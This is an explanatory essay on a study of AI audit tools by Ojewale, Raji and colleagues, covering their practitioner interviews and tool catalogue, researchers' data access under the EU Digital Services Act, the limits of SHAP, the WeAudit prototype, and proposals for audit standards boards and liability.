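# Gaps in AI Audit Tools: The Practitioner Interviews by Ojewale, Raji and Colleagues

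## What did the study ask, and how was it done?

An AI audit is an independent evaluation of the performance, risk or safety of an AI system. It helps people judge, for example, whether a company should sell the system or whether a court should keep using it. The European Union's Digital Services Act and a New York City law on automated hiring tools both call for audits. Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed the term "algorithm auditing" in 2014 for ways of detecting discrimination on online platforms, and researchers have since come to use it for almost any independent assessment of an automated system.

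In a well-known early audit in 2016, Julia Angwin and three colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores that a commercial program had given to people arrested in one Florida county to predict who would reoffend. They compared the scores with what those people went on to do, and reported that the program wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders far more often than white ones. The vendor disputed the analysis. This was an external audit, meaning one by outsiders such as journalists, academics, civil society groups or regulators. In an internal audit, the auditors work for the organisation under scrutiny but outside the team that built the system. Internal auditors usually get better access, but their employer may use the result for audit washing, which means making a system look acceptable without real scrutiny. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing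 Ecosystem*, describes a team effort to sort hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence, and argues that each approach involves a trade-off between access and credibility.

An audit tool here means any software, service, framework or other resource that helps someone carry out an audit, including a checklist or a database. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) asked what audit tools exist, which ones auditors use and how, and what auditors need. Earlier research had mostly dealt with fairness toolkits, which are software packages for measuring whether a model treats groups of people differently. For example, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jat Singh had compared six of them, and Wesley Deng and colleagues had documented how practitioners learn and use two. The new study covered a wider range of tools, from statements of principle to web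 scrapers.

The study grew out of the Open Source Audit Tooling project at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, one of the five authors, ran the project as a Mozilla fellow, and its first phase was a survey and taxonomy of audit tools. Mozilla described audits at the time as "surprisingly ad hoc", with auditors often working in isolation and with few resources. The project's glossary defined audits as "evaluations with an expectation for accountability". Ojewale's team use accountability in its legal and political sense, which means facing consequential judgement for what a system does. Much of the study's argument rests on the resulting standard, that even an accurate evaluation is an incomplete audit if nobody has to respond to it.

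Raji had already helped to survey the profession for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2023), which catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or near algorithmic auditing and drew on 152 survey responses and ten interviews. Of the survey respondents, 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, IBM's fairness toolkit, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Although most respondents used such tools, over 65% called accountability an unmet need, which the survey defined as a commitment by the audited organisation to fix the problems within a set time.

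### The interviews

Ojewale and colleagues held 27 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with 35 people at 24 organisations. Twenty-two interviews were with people in North America and five with people in Europe. The interviewees included engineers, lawyers, data journalists, professors and policy staff. Their employers ranged from large technology companies and startups to government agencies, universities, newsrooms, non-profits and consultancies. The researchers first wrote to people in their own professional networks who had done notable audit work, and found some of the others through referrals from colleagues.

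The figure of 35 people slightly overstates the study's breadth, because eight or nine of them took part in a single group session at a government employer. (The exact number is unclear because the list of participants assigns one number to two different employers.) A better guide to the number of separate conversations is 27. The quotations are also spread unevenly across participants, and one journalist, labelled P7, is quoted especially often.

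The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the researchers had a script but could change the order of questions and ask follow-ups. They asked how people had come to auditing, which audits had succeeded or failed, how they chose tools, when they built their own, what an audit cost and what tool they wished they had. In one question, they mentioned that some people were trying to build open-source audit tools and asked whether this was an important goal for the interviewee's own practice. This mild prompt is relevant to the paper's recommendations, which include open-source tools.

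The team then transcribed the interviews and coded them inductively: they tagged passages and drew themes from the tags instead of starting with a fixed list. Some tags recorded what a participant talked about, and others recorded attitudes and beliefs.

### The catalogue

The catalogue began in August 2022 with a search of academic audit studies, news stories, government and law-firm reports, case files and existing lists of tools. Part of the material came from the literature review for *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by the same five people. This first pass produced 148 tools, 79 of which were projects, papers or organisations the researchers already knew from their own work.

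They grouped these tools into 21 rough categories and searched for more, mainly where they had few examples. For each category, they combined its name with words like "audit" or "accountability" in English-language Google searches, and read the results 30 at a time until two pages in a row mentioned no specific audit tool. They also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and followed references from one tool to the next. This added 181 tools by October 2022. Another 61 followed by September 2023, bringing the total to 390.

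The researchers revised their categories when new tools did not fit the existing ones. The final scheme has 30 main categories in seven stages. One author also labelled every tool by licence, type of maker, intended user, audit target and format, and at least one other checked the labels. Of the 390 tools, 77.9% were free and open source, though the researchers point out that a search of public listings favours such tools.

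| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Example | Entries (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Decide which systems to audit and which harms to look for | AI Incident Database | 45 |
| Standards identification and management | Set the principles and norms for an audit | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist | 194 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a model or data through the operator | Google's AI Test Kitchen | 13 |
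| Data collection | Gather evidence about a system's behaviour independently | Selenium, which automates a web browser | 43 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a model's behaviour | Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit | 126 |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | Google's Facets, which visualises datasets | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organise action in response to the harms found | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub | 14 |

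The researchers' diagram of the audit process shows transparency infrastructure and data collection side by side as two routes to evidence. Judgement follows advocacy, and consequences follow judgement. An arrow also leads from judgement back to harms discovery, so that one audit can inform the next.

The seven counts add up to 437, more than 390, because a tool can count in more than one stage. The study's text gives somewhat lower stage counts than its table, such as 184 standards tools instead of 194. The table probably counts a tool once for every category it falls into, while the text counts it once per stage.

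### Six to one

The study's main comparison is between evaluation and the other stages. Ojewale and colleagues class standards, transparency infrastructure, data collection and performance analysis as evaluation. These four stages have 376 entries (194 + 13 + 43 + 126), while harms discovery, communication and advocacy have 61 (45 + 2 + 14). The ratio is about six to one, as it is with the lower counts in the running text (354 and 58).

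This ratio depends on what counts as an evaluation tool. Just over half of the 376 entries are standards tools, and many of those are documents, including 75 statements of principle and similar texts. Only 8% of the tools in that stage include any code or data. Without the standards stage, the ratio falls to three to one, and performance analysis alone outnumbers the 61 by only about two to one. The evaluation group also includes transparency infrastructure, a stage with almost no tools. Harms discovery accounts for 45 of the 61 entries, which leaves just 16 for everything that happens after the analysis. The ratio is therefore a crude summary. The catalogue has few tools for the work that follows an evaluation, and few for the stage where an operator would have to let auditors in.

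These stage counts come from the preprint of February 2024. The revised version, published in 2025 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, puts the total at 435 tools, which is the figure to cite for the catalogue as a whole. Evaluation would still lead by 376 entries to 106 even if all 45 added tools were for harms discovery, communication or advocacy.

### What the method can show

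The researchers searched harder for tools in sparse categories, including harms discovery and participatory methods, than in categories that already had many. An even-handed search would probably have found still more evaluation tools, so their method strengthens the finding of an imbalance.

The study's keyword searches were in English, and nearly all the examples it names are North American, European or Australian, so it provides little evidence about tools that auditors elsewhere build and document in other languages. It also covers the field only as it stood in 2022 and 2023. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a public list run by the intergovernmental economic organisation, was still gaining entries in June 2026, including a benchmark for AI agents that handle customer relations.

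A bigger problem is that a count of public tools measures neither their quality nor the need for them. Two good communication tools might be enough, and a hundred performance tools might all have the same flaw. There is little evidence about quality. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools. They found that most looked at usability and paid little attention to whether the tools change how people develop AI. Popularity doesn't help much either. The most copied GitHub projects in the catalogue by Ojewale's team are Scrapy and Selenium, general programs for web scraping and browser automation, and most of their users have presumably never audited anything.

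The catalogue also includes only a little general-purpose software, such as Selenium and the legal database Westlaw, which makes some gaps look wider than they are. An auditor can write a report in a word processor, draw the charts with ordinary plotting software and post the result on a website without using either of the two communication tools in the table. The count of two is therefore weak evidence of a gap unless auditors also say that they lacked something.

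That support has to come from the interviews, which have their own limits. The participants were mostly people the researchers knew or could reach through acquaintances, and the researchers audit AI systems themselves, so the two groups may well share a view of what is wrong with the field. Twenty-seven interviews with such a sample can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. Schiff and colleagues (2024) provide a partial check, since they interviewed AI ethics auditors for a separate study and also reported a lack of technical and data infrastructure.

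The interviewers asked about tools, obstacles and needs in general, not about the seven stages, and the team sorted the answers into stages afterwards. This avoided prompting participants with the researchers' categories, but makes omissions hard to interpret. Participants mentioned communication and advocacy tools less often than tools for other stages, perhaps because they had none to talk about or because the conversation never reached the topic.

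## What did the existing tools fail to support?

Auditors described problems at every stage of their work, including the two stages with the most tools. In a few places they had no tool, but more often the one they had was too vague to apply or belonged to the company they were auditing.

### Finding harms

External auditors often don't know which organisations use AI systems, let alone which systems harm people. A few tools help, such as Algorithm Tips, a database of systems in use in the United States that journalists or researchers could investigate, and the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm. But Ojewale and colleagues point out that incident databases mostly record harm after the event, often rely on second-hand reports and may not go far into causes. The makers of one database, AIAAIC, dispute how the underlying research describes it. Someone also has to notice a harm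 before it can be reported, and a job applicant rejected by software may never learn that software was involved.

As a remedy, participants most often suggested working with the people a system affects. One university researcher argued that different groups run into different biases, so auditors need to hear about their experiences and expectations. Tools for collecting reports from the public were fairly easy to find. Twitter, for instance, used the bug bounty platform HackerOne to let outsiders look for bias in its image-cropping algorithm. Fewer tools help auditors identify affected people and work with them over time, and the study's main example is a toolkit from the Washington state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. Participants also warned of "participation washing", where an organisation consults people for show without giving them pay or influence.

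A later review points to the same gap. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, sorted 226 tools by the people they serve and the stage of development they address. Of the 82 tools that came with any evidence of validation, 64 served developers and eight served the communities a system affects. Many of those eight are for monitoring a system that is already running. Only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, gives affected people a say in whether the system is worth building. The two reviews overlap because Kuehnert's team drew some of their candidate tools from the catalogue by Ojewale's team, but they also screened more than 1,300 papers themselves.

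### Choosing a standard

For standards, the catalogue has 75 statements of principle and similar documents, 41 checklists and other self-assessments, and six methods for setting standards together with affected groups. Despite this guidance, an interviewee at a large technology company said that many organisations that want to audit their systems "don't even know where to start".

Auditors found much of the guidance too vague to help them decide what to measure. They also found it too narrow because the templates and checklists focused on fairness. One civil society auditor wanted help with "the non-fairness components of an audit". A government auditor described combining open-source tools to cover explainability, privacy and transparency, which takes expertise that many audit teams lack. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covers safety, security and privacy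 as well as fairness, but its advice on how to test for them is broad.

Another civil society auditor, labelled P2, asked, "What are we auditing for?" P2 said that even with a legal benchmark in mind, it was unclear which metrics would show whether a system met it, and lawmakers were writing audits into policy anyway. The rules for New York City's hiring law, for example, call for a comparison of how often a tool selects candidates of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. An employer can publish those figures and comply without anyone having checked whether the tool picks good workers.

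Auditors wanted standards that were both consistent across audits and specific to the context, but these aims conflict because a standard that fits every system leaves most decisions about a particular system open. An interviewee at a large technology company proposed a layered format that might ease this conflict, with a short legal minimum, then precise and feasible ways to meet it, then best practices for organisations that want to go further. Auditors would still need regulators to answer their questions, and a university auditor who had tried to contact regulators said that half the time there was nobody to reach.

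### Getting data

Access to data was one of the problems participants raised most often. They could ask the operator for data or collect it themselves, and different organisations build the tools for each approach. Of the 12 tools for transparency infrastructure, which operators host, for-profit firms built nine (75%) and three (25%) were open source. For independent data collection, firms built 19% of the tools, and 73.8% were open source. Twelve tools is a small sample, but the contrast is expected because only an operator can build access into its own system.

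Auditors can collect data independently in several ways. In scraping, a program loads web pages and copies their contents. In data donation, volunteers share what a platform shows them or the data it holds about them, often through a browser extension. The news organisation The Markup built its own data donation tool, Citizen Browser, from scratch. Auditors can also simulate users by having a program such as Selenium operate a browser under an invented profile. They can then change one detail of the profile, such as its location, and see what the platform does differently.

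Each method has drawbacks. Scraping reaches only what the scraper's account can see, volunteers may differ from other users, and invented users may not behave like real ones. Scrapers also need constant repair. P7, a journalist, said, "They break all the time." Some of these methods carry legal risk.

Meanwhile, platforms were restricting official access to their data. Many researchers had relied on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs request data directly from a platform. One civil society auditor complained that Reddit had begun to charge for its API and that Twitter's prices had become "astronomical", and blamed the companies that were scraping both sites to train AI models. Boutopoulou (2026) writes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter ended its free research API in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its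 platforms, in 2024.

### Inside or outside?

Participants disagreed about whether auditors should try to regain access from operators. The auditor who complained about Reddit and Twitter wanted platforms to supply data and allow controlled experiments. Another said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data."

P7 thought "inside access can actually be a trap". One reason is that operators choose whom to admit, and another auditor said they let in only people willing to say nice things about the technology. Applicants often have to disclose what they plan to test, which could give an operator time to prepare. The operator also decides what to hand over, and participants reported that details such as how it had sampled the data were often missing. P7 preferred to analyse a system's outputs from outside, because "the outputs are the real-life impact". ProPublica's audit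 of reoffending scores supports this view, since the reporters needed the scores and the later arrest records but not the formula.

However, auditors cannot answer some questions from outside a platform. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. In *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), they describe asking for records of the posts users had reported and for moderators' internal guidelines, which no scraper can collect. An outside test can also show that two groups of users get different results without showing why.

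P7's ideal was an "inspectability API", a standard interface that every large platform would have to provide, through which researchers could test how the service treats different profiles and places. This would still be access through the operator, so P7 seems to object less to such access than to the operator's power to decide who gets it and what they see. Boutopoulou, who works for a British taskforce on the subject, treats scraping, data donation and an independent body that would share platforms' data as complementary, because each can provide data that the others cannot. This seems right, and the choice among them in a given audit should depend on the question.

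### Has access improved?

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to public data, and to give "vetted" researchers access to non-public data. Researchers apply to the platform for public data and to a national regulator for non-public data. The regulator is usually the Irish one, because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

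So far the second route has produced nothing. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected their request in February 2026 on five of seven counts, partly because their proof that they worked at universities was not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame, since they applied before much of the official guidance existed, but conclude that Article 40 will not make up for the data that researchers have lost. The European Commission, in *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), counted 49 applications by 19 May. According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, regulators had approved none by mid-September. Platforms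 must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these highly superficial, so applicants partly have to guess what to request.

At the time of the study, P7 was "very skeptical" of the European plan, arguing that platforms had always found ways to make required access useless. The results so far fit that skepticism, but regulators, not platforms, have held up the applications for non-public data. Nobody yet knows how platforms will respond to an approved application. P7 probably could not have applied anyway, because vetted researchers must belong to a research institution (European Commission, 2025).

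Access to public data has progressed further, though platforms handle requests very differently and dispute which data count as public. The Commission has fined X, formerly Twitter, for breaching this duty and others. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, in *The DSA Two Years On*, puts the fine at €120 million. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of services with these duties in August 2026. Reddit, one of the two platforms in the auditor's complaint, therefore now has a legal duty to give researchers access to data. Britain passed a law in 2025 that allows the government to set up a similar scheme, but the government has yet to decide how it would work.

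### Cleaning data

Auditors who do get data then have to make sense of it. A government auditor said "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables ...", what their columns are, and whether it makes sense to join them. A university researcher thought most of the value of data infrastructure came from cleaning the data. Yet Ojewale and colleagues found no tool for managing or processing audit data, and no participant named one.

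This gap exists partly because of how the researchers built the catalogue. Auditors can clean data with general-purpose software, and presumably do, but they can't use it to find out what an undocumented column means or whether the data they received match what the system used. One researcher also wanted tools to separate synthetic data from real data, because datasets had grown too large to check by hand.

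### Measuring performance

Performance analysis has more software than any other stage, and the main complaint was about its quality. An interviewee at a startup said, "I'm still not convinced of the validity, even ..."

SHAP, the catalogue's most popular performance analysis tool on GitHub, illustrates the worry. It divides the credit for a single prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a lender's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and one applicant's risk at 30%. SHAP splits the extra 20 points between income and existing debt by adding the two facts one at a time. If income comes first, it adds 12 points and debt then adds 8. If debt comes first, it adds 6 and income then adds 14. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives income 13 points and debt 7. With more inputs, it calculates or estimates the average over all possible orders. The method comes from game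 theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among the players.

At steps where an input is still missing, SHAP commonly fills the gap with values from other people. This can create applicants who could hardly exist, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. A government auditor similarly worried that tests that vary a model's inputs might use unrealistic combinations. SHAP values are also easy to misread. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, whom Ojewale's team cite, argue that the values may be unsuitable for judging whether a procedure is just or for telling people how to get a different decision. The applicant in the example learns that income accounts for 13 points, but not how much more income would secure the loan. Official guidance nevertheless often suggests explainability tools like SHAP.

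Participants wanted methods that others could inspect and reproduce. In the catalogue, 30.1% of performance analysis tools and 42.4% of explainability tools were proprietary, compared with 22.1% of all tools. Outsiders can't easily check proprietary methods, but openness only makes flaws easier to find and doesn't remove them. SHAP, for example, is open source and still has flaws.

Many tools measured fairness by narrow technical definitions and ignored whether the system worked at all. Only two were specifically for qualitative analysis, though auditors can read a system's outputs or interview its users without special software. More seriously, an auditor could measure the accuracy of software that claims to predict criminality without asking whether anyone should build it.

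Later research suggests that the quality problem extends to newer AI systems. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people in mid-2024 who evaluate systems based on large language models. Representational harms occur when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favourably than others or ignores it. Researchers have published many datasets, benchmarks and other instruments for measuring these harms, but no more than two of the 12 used any one instrument. All of them had rejected instruments that did not seem valid or did not fit their system. One found that many samples in a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detection merely contained gendered words. The same participant asked of the scores that such instruments produce, "when will this number become problematic?"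 Half of the participants were uncomfortable with public benchmarks under any circumstances, since a model might have seen the test during training.

Customer confidentiality or data licences kept participants from using some tools that looked useful. Some participants built their own tools because they had no time to search for existing ones. Eleven of the 12 worked for companies, mostly on their employers' own systems, so better access would not have solved these problems.

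The sample was small and hard to recruit. Harvey and colleagues cold-emailed 73 potential participants and got one interview, and they suspect that people who had struggled with the instruments were more willing to talk. They also asked participants about a prepared list of possible failings, including poor validity. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how instruments fail, but not of how often they fail.

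In the review by Kuehnert's team, only 36.3% of the 226 tools came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective, and that evidence was often a hypothetical case study. The reviewers relied on each tool's own documentation, so they may have missed tests that other people ran later, but an auditor in a hurry will probably miss them too. This lack of evidence, together with the doubts that auditors expressed, suggests that auditors are less able to evaluate AI systems than the large number of evaluation tools in the catalogue implies.

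### After the analysis

Both communication tools in the catalogue visualise datasets, so they would help an auditor explain a system's data more than the audit's findings. The advocacy tools are more varied. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub connects people who fight algorithmic cuts to public benefits, and the app Para helps gig workers avoid bad offers. Participants also saw obstacles unrelated to tools, especially a lack of funding. P2 thought it should be "as important to design the consequences and penalties" as to design the audit.

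Ojewale and colleagues found no registry of audit reports. This gap is more convincing than their finding of only two communication tools, because auditors can write reports in a word processor but still need a registry to collect them. Without one, auditors may repeat each other's work, and a journalist or regulator can't easily check whether a company fixed the problems an earlier audit found.

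Part of this gap has since closed. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a public library that their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built from the risk assessments and independent audit reports that large platforms must publish under the European law. Users can search it across companies and years. The search matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use different terms, and it can work poorly on tables and scanned pages. The library also covers only audits that this law requires and that the platforms pay for, so it would not include an investigation like ProPublica's.

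Readers can now follow a finding from one year to the next. In 2026, Pornhub's auditor rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. The company had again refused to introduce age checks across the site.

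## What lessons did the authors draw, and do they hold up?

Ojewale and colleagues draw two lessons from their study. The first is that people who build audit tools should look beyond evaluation to accountability. Better measurement, for example, would hardly have persuaded Pornhub to introduce age checks. The second is that auditors need common infrastructure, because many teams now assemble or build their own tools for each job.

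### From evaluation to accountability

The most direct proposal is to study and build tools for the neglected stages of harms discovery, communication and advocacy. The authors also want affected people to take part throughout an audit, from drafting the principles to choosing the metrics, and expect this to help mobilise the community behind the results.

The authors propose open-source tools in response to auditors' mistrust of proprietary software for performance analysis. They suggest that lawmakers could also require audit reports to be published with an explanation of their methods. But repeating an audit takes data as well as code. ProPublica published both for its reoffending analysis, so the vendor and many academics could rerun it and argue about the result. If a confidentiality agreement kept an auditor from publishing the data, outsiders couldn't check the findings even if they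 had the code.

### Retaliation and legal risk

The authors also want to protect auditors and the people who build their tools. Their main example is Ad Observer, a browser extension made by New York University researchers that let volunteers share the ads Facebook showed them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required it to do so, and dropped this explanation only after the FTC called it inaccurate.

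Facebook also used the word "unauthorized" several times when explaining the decision. The word matters because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime without defining the term. Auditors feared that scraping or even data donation might count as unauthorised access if a platform's terms of service forbade it. P7, the journalist, called the amount of legal work behind a single tool "insane". P24, a civil society auditor, said legal risk was also a major reason organisations hire outside auditors instead of doing the work themselves.

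Auditors also face less visible interference. One participant reported that the target of an audit had blocked its publication, and another that a target had unduly narrowed an audit's scope. A third raised the danger that employers might fire or demote internal auditors. Each account gets only a few words in the study, so together they are evidence that auditors face such pressure, but not of how often they do. The authors recommend legal reform, along with legal funds or services for auditors whom companies threaten over a report.

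The danger of prosecution was already smaller than the study implies. The authors cite a lawsuit by Christian Sandvig and other researchers who wanted to test websites with fake accounts, but they do not mention how it ended. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

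However, a test for discrimination may not count as security research, and none of this is the explicit exemption that P7 wanted. Companies can still sue. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, over research that relied partly on scraping. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, after the non-profit had spent months defending itself.

Facebook could close the Ad Observer team's accounts itself, without relying on a hacking law. An exemption from the Act would protect auditors from prosecution but not from losing their accounts. To prevent that, the law would have to require platforms to give researchers access, as Europe's Digital Services Act does.

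### From toolkits to infrastructure

Under the second lesson, the authors propose training materials to help newcomers and affected communities use the tools, since many auditors are not engineers. Auditors were often unsure which tool to choose, and P25, a government auditor, wanted guidance on matching tools to problems.

Audit tools also go out of date, and P7 suggested giving them expiry dates so that nobody relies on old ones. The authors want new tools to come with a maintenance plan, perhaps through a body like the Linux Foundation, which already hosts several open-source audit tools. A central repository would help auditors find existing tools and avoid duplicating them. This work needs many years of funding, and P7 hoped for funders who would pay for upkeep. P4, who worked at a startup, thought funders might be more willing to pay if auditors tied a model's faults to business results,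 but found that hard to do for "nebulous things, like fairness and bias".

The authors report that participants "unanimously agreed" on the need for shared infrastructure. This agreement is less informative than it sounds because shared infrastructure can mean a code library, a public data archive or a list of links, and few auditors would object to all of them. The interviewers' question about open-source tools may also have prompted some of the support.

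When participants described their own work, some had reasons not to share. P25 said that using existing tools "would just complicate that process". P3, an internal auditor whom the study lists under universities, said that control over the data sources "gives you power". P3 said the team's verdict on an algorithm carried weight because the team had built the infrastructure for testing it, so nobody could simply ask someone else.

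P25's remark is compatible with wanting shared tools, since a better tool might not complicate anything. P3's remark is harder to reconcile with the proposal, because a shared tool might let a manager who disliked one verdict get another. But P3's power seems to have come mainly from the data and the means of connecting algorithms to it. P3's team could publish its testing code and still be the only people able to run it on the organisation's data. A public data archive, which P12 at another startup wanted, would weaken that monopoly much more than publishing the code would.

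Sharing tools should help external auditors mostly by giving their work more legitimacy. Companies can dismiss an outsider's findings by attacking the method, which is harder if regulators and other auditors use the same one. But any flaws in a shared method affect everyone who uses it, and companies can tune a system to pass a test they know. The case for common infrastructure therefore seems strongest for collecting and cleaning data, where auditors now repeat each other's tedious work, and weaker for performance tests, where some variety is useful.

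### WeAudit

One of the missing kinds of tool now exists as a prototype. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a website where ordinary users look for harmful output from an image generator and report it in a way developers can use. A user enters two prompts and compares the pictures side by side. The site shows examples from earlier expert audits and the harms other users have already covered. In a report form, users describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. Other users can then discuss the report in a forum.

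The researchers tested the site with 45 students at a US university, who audited the image generator Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and could use the forum for another three weeks. The students filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared the output from different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The researchers also asked 84 crowdworkers to check the reports, and on average about 80% of those who checked a report understood why its author saw harm. Ten industry practitioners found the reports useful and could imagine using the system in their own work.

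This is encouraging, but the researchers had no comparison group using a plain prompt box, so it is unclear how much the design added. More than two thirds of the tags for affected groups were race or gender, which expert auditors already look for. The practitioners were also commenting on audits from outside their own work, and the researchers report no change to any model. One practitioner said expressions of surprise in the forum would help developers decide what to fix first, because such reactions predict what might cause a stir on Twitter. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a system like theirs leaves the company to decide whether to act.

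### Do the tools work?

Most evaluations in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* are small usability studies, and only four of the 37 publications directly discuss whether a tool causes the change its makers want. Often one person tries a tool alone on a familiar public dataset, such as the reoffending scores that ProPublica analysed. Such a study can't show whether that person could persuade a manager at work to delay a product because of the tool's results. Evaluators also tend to check whether a tool fits existing routines, even when its purpose is to change them.

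The review covers 27 tools, which its authors picked for variety. Only three were for third-party review, so it is better evidence about software for developers than about auditors' tools. Still, it exposes a weakness in the proposals for a central repository and for help in choosing tools. Both need evidence about which tools work, and hardly anyone has collected it. Without that evidence, a repository might give official approval to tools that do nothing.

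### Would better tools bring consequences?

The authors' companion paper, by Birhane and colleagues, has the broadest evidence on what happens after an audit. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They found that AI audits rarely led to concrete changes such as a product redesign or a new regulation. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, only 14% of abstracts contained the word "accountability".

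Journalists and campaigners achieved more concrete results. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to several reforms, including the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. Foxglove, a legal non-profit, challenged a visa-sorting algorithm in Britain, and the government stopped using it. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithm-driven cuts in support for people with developmental disabilities.

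Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's impact is more likely to depend on the choice of target, goals and scope than on the details of how auditors carry it out. This supports the first lesson, but it is also a reason not to expect too much from tools. Software can help an auditor find a target or a precedent, but it can't provide a lawyer or create a regulator that can impose fines.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison behind it is uneven. The academic sample is broad, while the journalism sample covers two of the most prominent outlets. Journalists also look for scandals, some of which might have led to reform without a careful audit. The same people wrote both papers, so neither independently confirms the other.

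Better tools could even do harm if companies use them for audit washing. Birhane and colleagues describe how HireVue commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its hiring software. HireVue defined the scope, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the analysis. The company announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group complained to the FTC. A better testing tool would not have stopped HireVue from defining the scope. Mandatory audits have a similar weakness. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that New York's hiring law gives auditors an incentive to meet only its minimum rules on independence.

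### Standards boards and liability

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a standing board as the remedy. It would keep revising audit standards with input from developers, regulators and the public, much as boards do in accounting. They argue that fixed standards soon go out of date as AI systems change, and that internal and industry-led audits lack credibility. They also want auditors to report a failure even if the company fixes it before release, and confidentiality agreements to be public so that readers know what an auditor may not say.

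A board does not guarantee good audits, however. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard for software that compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's. The standard came from the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, which has to follow rules on openness, balance and consensus. Laboratories have to test the software before using it in casework, and the standard's drafters wanted them to restrict its use where the tests revealed failures. Jin's team read five published test reports and found that all five could pass as compliant, but none restricted the software's use because of test failures. The standard often requires laboratories only to "consider" or "address" an issue, which they can do with little or no testing.

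Five reports under one standard are a small sample, but such tests matter because courts use them to judge evidence. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had established. In another, the court counted compliance with the standard in the evidence's favour. A limit in an audit report can therefore lead a court to exclude results, and a vague standard lets a laboratory omit that limit and still claim compliance.

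A board would probably also need the power to check and punish auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which Raji co-wrote, suggested a board that could discipline them. It also described advantages of having a regulator choose the auditor, or a central fund pay the auditor, instead of leaving this to the audited company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposed similar oversight, including fines. Unlike any audit tool, these arrangements would address the problem in the HireVue case.

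P13, the university auditor who often found nobody to talk to at regulators, suggested "insurance liability" and similar arrangements as an alternative to regulation. The idea has some appeal, because an insurer that has to pay for harm has its own reason to demand a proper audit. But the insurer has little reason to ask how the software works unless the people harmed know that software was involved, can sue and have a fair chance of winning. Liability would therefore need a rule like the one several participants wanted, a law that makes companies disclose their AI systems.

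## How far do the findings apply to audits of frontier models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Ojewale and colleagues' definition of AI covers "large machine learning base models", and their catalogue includes a few tools for them, such as ROOTS, which lets people search the training text of the language model BLOOM. But they stopped adding tools in September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of their examples concern online platforms, hiring software or public services. Applying their findings to today's frontier models therefore requires inference.

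Ojewale's *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop paper at the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, argues that even evaluation tools often test a model in one language and without regard to context. As a case study, Ojewale and collaborators built functional benchmarks in six languages. These generate new questions from a template, for instance by changing the names and numbers in a school maths problem, so a model can't pass by memorising answers. Performance varied considerably between languages.

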